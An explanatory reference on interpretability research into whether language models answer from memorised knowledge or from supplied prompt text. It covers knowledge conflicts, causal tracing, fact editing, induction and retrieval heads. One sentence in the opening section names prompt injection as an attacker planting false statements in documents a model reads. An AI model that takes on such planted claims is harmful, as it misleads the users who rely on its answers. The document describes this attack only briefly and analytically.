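# Prior Belief and Supplied Context in Language Model Answers: What Decides What a Model Asserts

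## What does it mean for an answer to come from memory or from the prompt?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, computes a probability for every token that could come next, outputs one, appends it to the input and runs again. In *PatchLens*, an introduction to model internals for non-experts, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note that each run can use only the weights, which are the numbers set by training, and the text of the prompt. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone. Anything else in an answer has to come from the prompt.

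Memory and the prompt can disagree, and neither should be trusted automatically. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of a sentence calling Argentina's men's football team the world champions. The sentence was true from 2022 until Spain beat Argentina in the 2026 final. A model whose training data stop before that match can be relied on for the right answer only if the prompt includes the result. In the opposite case, an attacker plants a false statement in a document that the model reads, which security researchers call prompt injection, and a user would want the model to keep to what it learned in training.

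### One question in four versions

The question "What is the capital of Poland?" can reach a model in several ways, and they differ in what the reply reveals.

| Version | Prompt | Answer the weights favour | Answer the text favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | What is the capital of Poland? | Warsaw | none |
| Agreeing passage | The capital of Poland is Warsaw. What is the capital of Poland? | Warsaw | Warsaw |
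| Contradicting passage | The capital of Poland is London. What is the capital of Poland? | Warsaw | London |
| Invented subject | The capital of Velmora is London. What is the capital of Velmora? | none | London |

The reply to the bare question is the model's closed-book answer, which comes from the weights because nothing else is available. The agreeing passage tests very little, since the model would answer Warsaw whether it copied the word from the passage or ignored the passage. *DisentQA* (2022) has a set of training examples with the same structure. One passage lists the seven neighbours of Ukraine, and both the passage and the weights support the answer Ukraine. The passage and the weights support different answers only after an edit replaces Ukraine with Brazil in the passage.

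With the invented country, the answer "London" almost certainly comes from the passage. This shows that the model can use the passage, but not which source it would follow if its weights held a different answer. Partly for this reason, *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) tested each of 122 types of fact with fifty real names, such as that of the singer Adele, and fifty that GPT-4 made up.

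A reply can show whether the answer came from memory or from the prompt only when the prompt contradicts the model's closed-book answer. Such a case is called a knowledge conflict, and the context-following rate is the share of these conflicts in which the model gives the prompt's answer. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) gave a method for making many of them: take a question, its answer and a passage that contains the answer, then replace every occurrence of the answer with another name. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, shortened the passage to one sentence. The Poland and London example comes from their paper. They combined 248 countries with each other's capitals to make almost 63,000 prompts, then recorded which city each reply named. The models were Pythia and GPT-2, which are small by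 present standards. At least 80% of replies named one of the two expected cities, but some named neither.

A conflict between memory and prompt is informative only if the model can answer the question from memory. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) therefore keeps only the questions that a model answers correctly with no passage present. Fouilhé and colleagues, who repeated the Poland experiment on 31 models and added five other kinds of fact, show why this check is needed. When a prompt named a false author for a book, GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models almost never replied with the true one. But the same models recalled none of the authors without a passage, so these replies are not evidence that the prompt overrode memory. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85% or more of capitals and official languages, so for those facts the prompt did compete with memory.

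Even a clean conflict between memory and prompt shows which one the answer came from only for the wording tested. In the same experiments, Qwen3-14B gave the memorised capital in 0.0% of conflicts when the question followed the pattern "Q: … A:", but in 95.0% when the prompt ended "Of course, the capital of Poland is", although the contradicting statement was the same. Such prompts may also differ from ordinary use. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that outright contradictions are rare in the text that search systems retrieve, and that artificial datasets exaggerate their effect. A context-following rate measured on deliberately awkward prompts therefore doesn't estimate how often users meet the problem.

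### True to the world or true to the text

Whether London is a wrong answer to the third prompt depends on the task, regardless of where the answer came from. The right answer is Warsaw if the task is to state what is true of the world, and London if it is to report what the supplied text says. Asking "According to the passage, what is the capital of Poland?" would make London right and Warsaw a misreading. The prompt that Yu and colleagues used does not specify which is wanted, and they describe the task as ambiguous on this point. A high context-following rate therefore can't be judged good or bad until the task is specified.

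The standards do not always conflict. In the World Cup case, a supplied passage reporting Spain's victory is true, so an answer that follows it is both correct and faithful, and only outdated weights would lead the model to a different answer. There are no real facts about Velmora, so faithfulness is the only standard that applies.

Models do not switch cleanly between relying on the passage and relying on memory when the task changes. *Task Matters* (2025) compared tasks that call for the passage with tasks that call for the model's own knowledge. Performance fell on both when the passage contradicted what the model had learned, and the same passage could help or harm depending on which source the task required. On tasks that called for the model's own knowledge, an implausible false passage did less harm than a plausible one, because models more often kept to what they had learned. Contradiction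 did not lower performance on tasks that needed no factual knowledge.

Either source can therefore lead to a confident error, a false answer that the model gives without hedging or to which it assigns a high probability. An answer can have one of these properties without the other. Argentina is a confident error if it comes from outdated weights, and London is one if the user wanted the truth and the model repeated the passage's claim.

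### Prior belief and three kinds of familiarity

Warsaw and London are single words, but a model computes far more than one word before it answers. It gives each token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, and converts the scores into probabilities by the rule

p(t) = exp(z_t) / Σ_u exp(z_u),

where z_t is the logit of token t and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities equals the difference between the two logits, which is why many experiments report a single "logit difference" between the memorised answer and the prompt's answer.

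A model's prior belief is its distribution over answers when the question comes without the added context. The phrase implies nothing about a mind. The closed-book answer is only what the model produces from this distribution, and two models that both reply Warsaw may differ a good deal in how much probability they leave for Kraków. Du and colleagues measure the effect of a passage by comparing the distribution with the passage to the distribution without it. Their persuasion score is

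Σ_a p(a | passage, question) · ln [ p(a | passage, question) / p(a | question) ],

which is zero when the passage changes nothing. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model begins with 0.90 on Warsaw, 0.08 on Kraków and 0.02 on London. An agreeing passage that moves these to 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005 scores about 0.05. A contradicting passage that moves them to 0.25, 0.01 and 0.74 scores about 2.33. The measure thus registers some influence from the agreeing passage even though the reply stays the same, which a count of replies would miss. It does not follow that the word Warsaw came from the passage; the model would have produced it anyway. In practice Du and colleagues looked only at the probabilities of the next token, because sampling many full answers costs too much computation.

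Researchers often explain a strong prior belief by familiarity, and the word covers at least three different conditions.

To estimate how often facts appear in training text, Yu and colleagues searched the Pile, the corpus used to train the Pythia models, for each country, each city, and documents containing both. This last count best approximates how often the fact appears. By that measure, China and Beijing are in the top tenth of pairs, and Guinea-Bissau and Bissau are in the bottom tenth. Many studies count only the subject's name, which is easier but less exact.

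Entity recognition, the internal signal that a name is known, is distinct from recall of any given fact. Marie Curie's name is common in training text, but the street where she lived as a child presumably is not, so a model may recognize her name without being able to recall the street.

A model may also respond to the familiar form of a question. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) shows a model answering "France" to "Where is Paris located?", and also to "Where is Paris undefined?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which keep the grammatical pattern but make no sense. Because Paris and France might be associated strongly enough for any sentence to produce the pair, Shaib and colleagues trained OLMo-2 models on facts in which each type of relation had its own sentence pattern. When antonyms reversed the meaning but the usual pattern remained, the instruction-tuned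 models still completed 90 to 93% of pairs, close to their score on the original wording. Accuracy on the antonym prompts fell to between 41 and 56% when the pattern came from another type of relation, so the form contributed something beyond the names. When random words filled the usual pattern, accuracy was at most 24%, so the answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is an extreme case.

The question "What is the capital of Velmora?" has a familiar form, but the name is unknown and no fact answers it. A result about familiarity with the form, the name or the fact may not apply to the other two.

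### Where the two sources meet inside the network

A model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. In each layer, the attention heads add their output to this stream, and then the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer adds its own (*Locate, Steer, and Improve*, 2026). An attention head moves information from earlier positions to the current one. An MLP layer transforms the vector at a single position without using the others, and researchers think these layers store many of the model's factual associations. After the last layer, a step called unembedding converts the vector at the final position into logits.

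Each component adds its output to the same vector, so researchers can estimate how far each one pushes the answer towards Warsaw and how far towards London. Yu and colleagues did this for all 384 attention heads of Pythia-1.4b and found some that consistently promoted the memorised city and others that promoted the city in the prompt.

This reference uses two labels that describe functions and may not correspond to separate circuits in the network. The familiarity pathway is whatever computation pushes a model towards an answer because of regularities learned in training, whatever the prompt says. The context pathway is whatever computation carries information from the prompt into the answer. The architecture alone gives a reason to doubt that they are separate. The answer forms at the last position, so attention has to carry "London" forward from an earlier one. But attention also has to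 carry information about "Poland" forward before the model can answer Warsaw from memory. The vectors for the passage also go through the same MLP layers as everything else.

Experiments also support this view. Augenstein reports that her group removed most of the MLP neurons under study without changing the model's predictions much, which is evidence against the idea that knowledge is stored mainly in those neurons. Fouilhé and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Li, Chen and Tong in which "memory heads" and "context heads" swapped roles after slight changes in the degree of conflict. Any further claim, such as that the familiarity pathway is fast and associative and the context pathway slower, needs separate evidence.

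### Four tools for looking inside

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes methods that observe a network from methods that intervene in it. Observation can show that an internal value correlates with an answer. An experimenter has to change the value to show that it affects the answer.

Activation patching provides causal evidence by copying an internal value from a run on one prompt into a run on another and measuring how the output changes. When Lincroft and colleagues take the vector at "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and insert it into a prompt about the Colosseum, the prediction changes from Rome to Paris.

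Ablation replaces a value with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, to see whether the behaviour breaks. Like patching, it is a causal test, but it is less precise. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that deleting a value can disturb everything it carried, including the language of the prompt, whereas a patch can change only the landmark.

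The logit lens applies the unembedding step to the vector at a middle layer and lists the tokens closest to that vector. Fouilhé and colleagues used this method and found that the memorised capital and the one given in the prompt separate decisively only in the second half of the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) classes the method as correlational and adds that a middle layer may organise information in a form that the unembedding step cannot properly read.

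A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites one of the language model's internal vectors as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is called a feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) stresses that a feature being active on a passage shows only correlation. To test whether it affects the output, researchers can remove the feature or steer with it. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) describes steering as adding the feature's direction to the internal state and comparing the output before and after.

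Joshi and colleagues recall an earlier finding about BERT, an older language model. A probe (a simple classifier trained to read off a property) could identify parts of speech from BERT's internal states with over 97% accuracy. But when other researchers removed the information that such probes rely on, BERT's ability to predict words barely changed, so the model seems to have made little use of that information.

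Causal tools have limits too. A patch that restores a behaviour shows that the value was sufficient in that setting, and a patch that breaks it shows that the value was necessary, but Heimersheim and Nanda warn that neither result implies the other. A component can also look less important than it is, because other heads may compensate when an experimenter disables one. In one study, they compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. What an experiment traces also depends on the choice of prompts. If the London prompt receives a value from a run whose passage names Paris as Poland's capital, the experiment traces the city that the text supplied. Tracing what the weights hold about the country would require the second run to ask about France instead.

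## How does a model recall a fact, and how does it read one from the prompt?

To complete "The capital of Poland is" from memory, a model has to retrieve "Warsaw" and move it from the position of "Poland" to the next position, "is", where the answer forms.

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the account that most research now starts from. Early attention heads gather information about the subject at the last token of its name, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones. If "Pietro Mennea" is split into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea", for example, only "nea" can draw on the whole name. In the prompt "The capital of Poland is", there is little to gather, because "Poland" is a single token in many models. MLP layers then add attributes of the subject to the vector at this last token, which for Poland might include Warsaw, Polish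 and the złoty. Attention also carries the relation, here "capital of", to later positions. Finally, heads in later layers move the requested attribute, Warsaw, from "Poland" to "is".

Most of the evidence for these steps comes from experiments that two groups published in 2022 and 2023. These experiments are now dated, since they used models with only 1.5 to 6 billion parameters, and later tests have confirmed some of the findings and corrected others.

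### Damaging a name and repairing one vector

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed causal tracing, a form of activation patching, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. The method runs the model three times on one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

- In the clean run the model predicts "Seattle", and the experimenters record every internal vector.
- In the corrupted run they add random noise to the input vectors of "Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
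- In the restoration run they keep the noise but put back one clean vector, at one position and one layer, and let the computation continue from there.

If the answer returns, the restored vector carried something that the noise had destroyed. The measure is the indirect effect,

IE = p(Seattle | noise, one vector restored) − p(Seattle | noise).

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at the last token of the name, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. When Meng and colleagues restored only the output of the MLP layers at that position, they recovered up to 6.6 points. Restoring only the output of the attention layers there recovered 1.6. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more.

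Restoring a vector at a low layer might help because the vector already holds the fact, or because MLP layers further up turn it into the fact. To find out which, the group froze the MLP outputs at that position in their corrupted state and repeated the restorations. Restoring vectors at the lowest layers now had no effect, while restoring them at higher layers kept most of its effect. Freezing the attention outputs did not produce this difference between layers. So the middle MLP layers turn the subject's identity into information the model can use to answer.

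The group's hypothesis was that these layers work as a store of keys and values, in which a vector k that stands for the subject retrieves a vector v that holds its properties. They tested it by rewriting one layer's weight matrix W so that a chosen subject retrieved a new value:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ chosen so that Ŵk = v.

Here C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, and including it limits the damage to other facts. On a standard editing benchmark, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 99.6%, so this result is weak evidence about where the fact was stored before the edit. Hase and colleagues showed in 2023 that edits to other layers can also change a fact, so a successful edit does not establish where the model originally stored it.

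### Following the attribute to the last position

Causal tracing locates useful information but does not show how it reaches the answer. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this with attention knockout, a method that stops one position from attending to another over a range of neighbouring layers and measures how far the probability of the answer falls. They applied it to about 1,200 prompts that GPT-2 completed correctly and a similar number for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

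When the last position could not attend to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability fell by up to 60%. When it could not attend to the other words, the probability fell by 35 to 45%, at earlier layers. The last position thus takes in the relation before the subject, and this order was the same whether the subject came first or last in the sentence. In the Poland prompt, "is" would take in the request for a capital before it takes in "Poland". Information can still leak through other positions before the blocked layers, which is why the experimenters blocked several layers at once.

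Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the subject's vector at this point to see what it held, and took the fifty top-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" these included Marvel, Ultron and Stark. Leaving out common words, they measured what share of the fifty also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to almost 50% at the last token of the name and stayed much lower at other positions. In GPT-2, the share was only 4.1% for the average of the name's input vectors, so the network adds most of these associations. Deleting the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers cut the share by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for attention layers. The logit lens works poorly on early layers and may exaggerate the rise, but that would not explain the difference between the two deletions.

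Up to this point, nothing has selected the capital from the other facts about Poland. For each layer, the researchers checked whether the top token in attention's output alone at the last position was the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2, this was true in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for the MLP layers' output. The same answer ranked only about 1,000th on average when the lens was applied to the subject's vector, so the heads were not simply passing on a word that already stood out there.

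Part of the fact may be stored in the attention heads themselves. Each head has one set of weights that determines where it attends and another that determines what it writes. In 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2, and 39.3% in GPT-J, the writing weights of at least one head mapped part of the subject's name directly to the attribute. The mappings involved 150 heads in GPT-2, mostly between layers 24 and 45. This is evidence against the common shorthand that MLP layers hold knowledge and attention only moves it.

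### What later tests confirmed and corrected

A model can complete a factual sentence correctly without recalling the fact. It may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it learned where the author was born, or because the name looks Swedish. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined the 1,209 facts used in much of the work with GPT-2 XL. They judged that the model could have completed 510 of them using such shortcuts, and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for it to have memorised.

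They therefore built new test sets for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. A prediction counted as confident if it appeared among the top three for at least five paraphrases of the prompt. For the shortcut cases they used invented people, since no model can have memorised facts about them. Exact recall cases also had to have a popular subject, a correct answer and no detectable cue in the name or the wording. Causal tracing again pointed to the middle MLP layers for exact recall, but to late MLP layers at the last position for shortcuts and guesses. The earlier averaged results had therefore mixed different processes.

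Saynova and colleagues also found the middle layers important when the model continued ordinary sentences that didn't require it to recall a fact, so those layers' processing of a subject is not limited to factual questions.

The roles of attention and MLP layers also vary between model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated causal tracing on 17 models, with 100 correctly completed facts for each. GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B showed the familiar early MLP site. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs had the larger effect. Yet this effect hardly shrank when they severed those attention layers, as Meng and colleagues had done with MLP layers. Choe and colleagues think this is because severing suppresses attention incompletely, and they report that deleting the output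 of five layers at a time supports the attention result. Compensation by other layers could also explain the mismatch. The Qwen finding is less secure than the abstract suggests, but it is a good reason not to assume that MLP layers play the same role in every model.

Later evidence supports the role of the name's last token in recall more consistently than the role of a particular type of layer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied causal tracing to four models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. All four had an early site at the name's last token, mainly in the MLP layers, and a late site at the answer position, mainly in attention. These models usually let every position attend to every other, so the last token matters even when heads can attend to the whole name from other positions.

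In theory, a transformer could recall facts in more than one way. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that a small network can store all the answers about a subject in one vector, with a block for each relation, and then select the block that the question asks for. Either an MLP or a set of attention heads, one for each relation and with no MLP, can make the selection. For N subjects and R relations, the vector needs a length of about 6R log N, which grows much more slowly with the number of subjects than with the number of relations. Both designs are theoretical constructions, and trained models may use neither.

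Many recent maps of larger networks also rely on attribution patching, which estimates the effects of many patches from gradients instead of running each one. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) points out that patching results are sensitive to nonlinearities and design choices, and that gradient-based estimates can favour the wrong components when attention weights shift. A location found only by this method needs checking with real patches.

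### Copying "London" from a passage

Adding a sentence before the prompt gives "The capital of Poland is London. The capital of Poland is". The model could then produce "London" by continuing the repetition, without any information about Poland.

A pair of attention heads in different layers can do this. The earlier head copies into each position some information about the token before it, so the vector at "London" now records that "is" came just before. The later head, working at the final "is", looks for an earlier position with that record. It finds "London", attends to it and raises its logit. Researchers call the later head an induction head. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define it by two properties, which they measure on a random sequence of tokens that repeats:

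- prefix matching, which means that the head attends to the token that followed the current or recent tokens last time;
- copying, which means that the head's output increases the logit of the token it attends to.

Random tokens suit the purpose because training could not have taught the model what follows them. If the model predicts the second half of the sequence, it must be using the first half.

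Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models during training and found that induction heads form during the same short period when models become much better at using earlier text. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted too. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of this ability. They had only correlational evidence for large models, and they hypothesized, more broadly, that induction heads account for most learning from the prompt.

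Later work adds causal evidence from somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested three models on artificial token sequences. Disabling all induction heads reduced the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance-level prediction. The model with 3 billion did much worse than before but still beat chance. Disabling the same number of other heads made little or no difference. Predicting artificial sequences is the task induction heads are best suited to, so the result does not show how much ordinary reading depends on them.

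Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. If the prompt ends with "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", the word before the answer is not "is", so a search for the same preceding token finds nothing useful. Olsson and colleagues suggested that larger models also match tokens that are similar in meaning. Even an exact match does not guarantee copying. When Fouilhé and colleagues ended the prompt with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", which repeats the wording of the false statement and should favour copying, Qwen3-14B nearly always kept to the memorised capital.

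### Finding one sentence in a long document

In a long prompt, the relevant sentence may be tens of thousands of tokens away from the question. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the attention heads that retrieve it. They hid a sentence, such as one recommending a sandwich in San Francisco's Dolores Park, in 1,000 to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked the model about it. They counted a hit for a head when the token it attended to most was in the hidden sentence and was also the token the model was generating. A head's retrieval score is the share of the hidden sentence's tokens that it hits, so a head that hits nine tokens of a ten-token sentence scores 0.9.

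Across about 600 such tests per model, only 3 to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, the threshold for a retrieval head. Between 45 and 73% scored zero. In a version of Llama-2-7B trained for long prompts, twelve retrieval heads were active in every context, while weaker ones were active only for certain phrases. Later fine-tuning largely preserved the pattern of scores across heads. Scores in a base model and the models derived from it correlated above 0.8, compared with less than 0.1 between model families.

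Masking the fifty strongest heads, about 5% of the total, lowered every model's score on the hidden-sentence test to below 50, while masking random heads did much less harm. The models' errors were still fluent. One model recommended going to the beach, and when fewer heads were masked, a model could mention the sandwich but leave out the park. On questions about recent news articles, which Wu and colleagues chose so that the answers would not be in the weights, masking lowered the accuracy score by 9.2 to 23.1%.

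Masking retrieval heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct barely changed its results on exam and arithmetic questions when it answered directly, without writing out its reasoning. Performance dropped when it did write out its reasoning, and so had to refer back to the question and its own earlier steps. Some heads that copying requires are therefore not needed for answers that come mostly from the weights. The result does not separate all reading from all recall, because the model still had to read the question to answer directly, and evidently used other heads to do so.

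The number of reading heads depends on what counts as reading. The retrieval score doesn't count a head that attends to the right sentence while the model writes different words. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) therefore scores heads by how strongly they attend from the question to the passage that answers it, whatever the model writes. *DySCO* (2026), which uses these heads to steer attention in long prompts, reports that researchers typically select 1 to 2% of all heads this way.

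Other definitions pick out different heads. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) identifies "contextual heads", which influence how a model distributes attention over the whole prompt. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, only five of the top twenty contextual heads were also among the top twenty retrieval heads. The contextual heads were mostly in middle and late layers, while retrieval heads were spread over the network. *AttnComp* (2025) found middle-layer heads in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that paid noticeably more attention to relevant evidence. Attention to the first token of the supplied text grew when that text was less relevant. Wu and colleagues had seen something similar in failed retrievals, where the retrieval heads attended mainly to the first token of the input.

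The set of active retrieval heads can also change from one word to the next. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) identifies the active heads again at each step of writing and uses them to choose which parts of the prompt the model may see. A fixed list of context-reading heads is therefore a summary over many prompts and steps.

### Why a head attends to one word and not another

A statement that a head attended to "London" leaves open why it did. Attention scores give a way in. To decide how strongly position q should attend to position k, a head multiplies the two vectors through a learned matrix:

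score(q, k) = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k.

It then converts the scores for all positions into weights that sum to one. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, rewrite each vector as a sum of features, using sparse autoencoders. If x_q is the sum of a_i f_i and x_k is the sum of b_j g_j, where f and g are feature directions and a and b their strengths, the score becomes

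score(q, k) = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (f_iᵀ W_QK g_j) + terms for biases and for what the autoencoder missed.

Every term pairs a feature of the attending position with a feature of the attended one, so researchers can list which pairs raised the score.

They applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from 2024, using a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". An earlier analysis had shown only that the answer came from the first "Sally". The new analysis showed both steps of induction. At the first "Sally", some attention heads attended to the "Aunt" before it because a feature for first names matched a feature for titles. These heads then marked Sally as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads gave the first "Sally" a high attention score, partly because it was a name and partly because it was the name of an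 aunt or uncle.

The researchers then suppressed the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally", only where these heads used it for matching. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common aunt names instead. They had to intervene on 3 to 10% of heads, but fewer than half as many were enough when they held the attention of all other heads fixed, which suggests that later heads normally compensate.

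So the match in a current model depends on categories learned in training as well as on a repeated token. If the Poland prompt works in a similar way, heads at the final "is" might favour "London" because it is a city, it follows "is" and an earlier clause marked it as a capital. This is a guess, since no one has traced that prompt with this method.

The method has a limit that matters when the prompt conflicts with what the model recalls. The weight a head gives one position depends on its scores for all the others, so a full explanation also has to cover why the other positions got less weight. Kamath and colleagues can see negative contributions but have to find the important ones by hand.

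### Copying a word is not the same as using a passage

A passage about the invented country of Velmora might read "Velmora's government left Kraków for London in 1990". To name the capital, a model has to infer that the government sits in the capital and that London is its current location. An attention head that copies whatever it attends to would copy Kraków as readily as London.

Models appear to have separate mechanisms for copying exact words and for copying meaning. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attention heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words or concepts. The concept heads attend to the ends of multi-token words and are responsible for tasks such as translating a word. The token heads are essential when the copy must be exact, as with nonsense strings. When Feucht and colleagues disabled the token heads,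 models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated word for word. A test that counts only verbatim repetition would record this as a failure to read, even though the models had carried over the text's meaning.

When a model checks or applies a concept rather than just carrying it over, the roles of the prompt and the weights become hard to separate. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. Attention heads copied the letter B from the prompt, but they attended to that option because a "correct answer" feature was active on it, and this feature depends on what the model learned about the war. Moving the feature to another option changed the letter the model gave.

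Another of their prompts asks whether the colour of a banana is yellow. They found that some heads attended more strongly when "yellow" was paired with "banana", and others when "red" was. Replacing a yellow feature with a red one on the attending side changed the answer from yes to no. They found no clear evidence that the model first recalls the colour and then compares it with the text. Instead, these heads use learned associations, stored in the weights, to match words in the prompt.

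### Both traces, layer by layer

The table compares recall with reading for the same final words. It combines findings from several models, so the rows show the order of the steps but not the exact layers where they happen.

| Depth | No passage | After "The capital of Poland is London." | What both use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | MLP layers start adding attributes at "Poland" | The same can happen at both mentions of "Poland"; a head also marks "London" as the word after "is" | The layers that process "Poland" |
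| Middle | "Capital of" reaches the last position | "Capital of" reaches the last position; some heads begin to favour the relevant sentence | A representation of the request |
| Upper | Heads attend to "Poland" and move "Warsaw" | Heads attend to "London" and copy it | Attention from the last position to an earlier one |
| Output | The logit of Warsaw rises | The logit of London rises, perhaps along with that of Warsaw | One vector and one unembedding step |

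The clearest difference is therefore which position the prompt's last token draws on in the upper layers. Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues tested this in *From RAGs to rich parameters* (2024) by giving Llama and Phi models a passage with the question. The last token drew on informative words in the passage instead of the subject in the question. A follow-up, *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), ran causal tracing on more than 1,200 standard facts in Llama-2 and Phi-2, with passages written by GPT-4. Restoring the subject's last token had a smaller effect than it did without a passage, and the prompt's last token drew directly on the word in the passage that stated the attribute.

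Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that the models hardly use their parametric memory in this setting, but their evidence supports only the narrower claim that the last position stops depending on the subject in the question. The MLP layers may still add "Warsaw" to the vector at "Poland" without any attention head copying it to the last position. The passage also normally names the subject, so recall could start from that mention instead. The models date from 2023 and have fewer than 13 billion parameters, so the shift may be stronger or weaker in current models.

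Recalling a fact and reading one from the prompt are also similar in the upper layers. A head that moves "Warsaw" from "Poland" and a head that copies "London" perform the same kind of operation, but they attend to different places and their writing weights transform what they find there differently. The labels "memory head" and "context head" therefore describe a head's effect on a set of prompts, not a type of component. A head that attends to the passage can also bring back recalled material, because MLP layers may add information about England and the Thames to the vector at "London".

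*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces one example of how Claude 3.5 Haiku uses information from the prompt to recall facts from its weights. Given an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The prompt supplied Dallas, and the weights supplied the state and its capital. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". Along with this two-step route, the model used a more direct association between Dallas and Austin.

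Lindsey and colleagues selected this example from the cases where their method worked. They say the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. It also takes attention patterns as given, a gap that Kamath and colleagues later set out to fill. Lindsey and colleagues also report signs of circuits that track what the model has learned about, which may affect whether it recalls a fact at all. But the swap from Texas to California is a causal test on the real model, and it shows that recall can start from a word in the prompt. If the passage says that London is the capital of Velmora and the question asks which river runs through Velmora's capital, the model needs both the passage and its weights to answer "Thames".

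## What decides between a recalled answer and one given in the prompt?

Given the prompt "The capital of Poland is London. The capital of Poland is", attention heads in the upper layers can bring both Warsaw and London to the last position. In the simplest account, the contributions towards each city add up in the residual stream, and the model outputs the city with the larger total.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that recall gives Warsaw a lead of 3 logits over London, while copying gives London a lead of 4 over Warsaw. London is then ahead by d = 4 − 3 = 1. By the rule that turns logits into probabilities, London's share of the probability that the two cities hold between them is

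p(London) / [p(London) + p(Warsaw)] = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

which is 73% for d = 1. If the model had learned the fact better and recall gave Warsaw a lead of 5, d would be −1 and London's share would be 27%. The model would now answer Warsaw, although neither the passage nor the strength of copying had changed.

The sum follows from the architecture, apart from a rescaling of the final vector that affects both cities alike. Experiments can test the further assumption that each push keeps its size when something else changes. If it does, removing recall from the first case leaves London ahead by 4, with 98% of the shared probability, and removing copying leaves Warsaw ahead by 3, with 95%. An experimenter could then predict the effect of removing any combination of components from the effects of removing each one alone.

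### Lowering London instead of raising Warsaw

Yu and colleagues found that some heads in Pythia-1.4b promote the memorised city and others promote the city in the prompt, which fits this account. But Ortu, Jin and colleagues note in *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) that Yu's group had difficulty raising the share of memorised answers by scaling up attention weights. Ortu and Jin's group succeeded with a method that targeted fewer weights.

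They used GPT-2 small (117 million parameters, 144 attention heads) and Pythia-6.9B. Each of their 10,000 prompts had the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", and they kept only facts that the model completed correctly without the false statement. GPT-2 small gave the false answer 96% of the time. "Redefine" is arguably an instruction to give that answer, so the rate is weak evidence of how the model responds to ordinary prompts.

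Most of the false answer's lead at the last position came from attention layers, and almost none of it came from the first five layers. In one later layer, two heads supplied 75% of the layer's push towards the false answer, and in another, two heads supplied 65%. Two heads in the last two layers supplied about 70% of all the push in the other direction.

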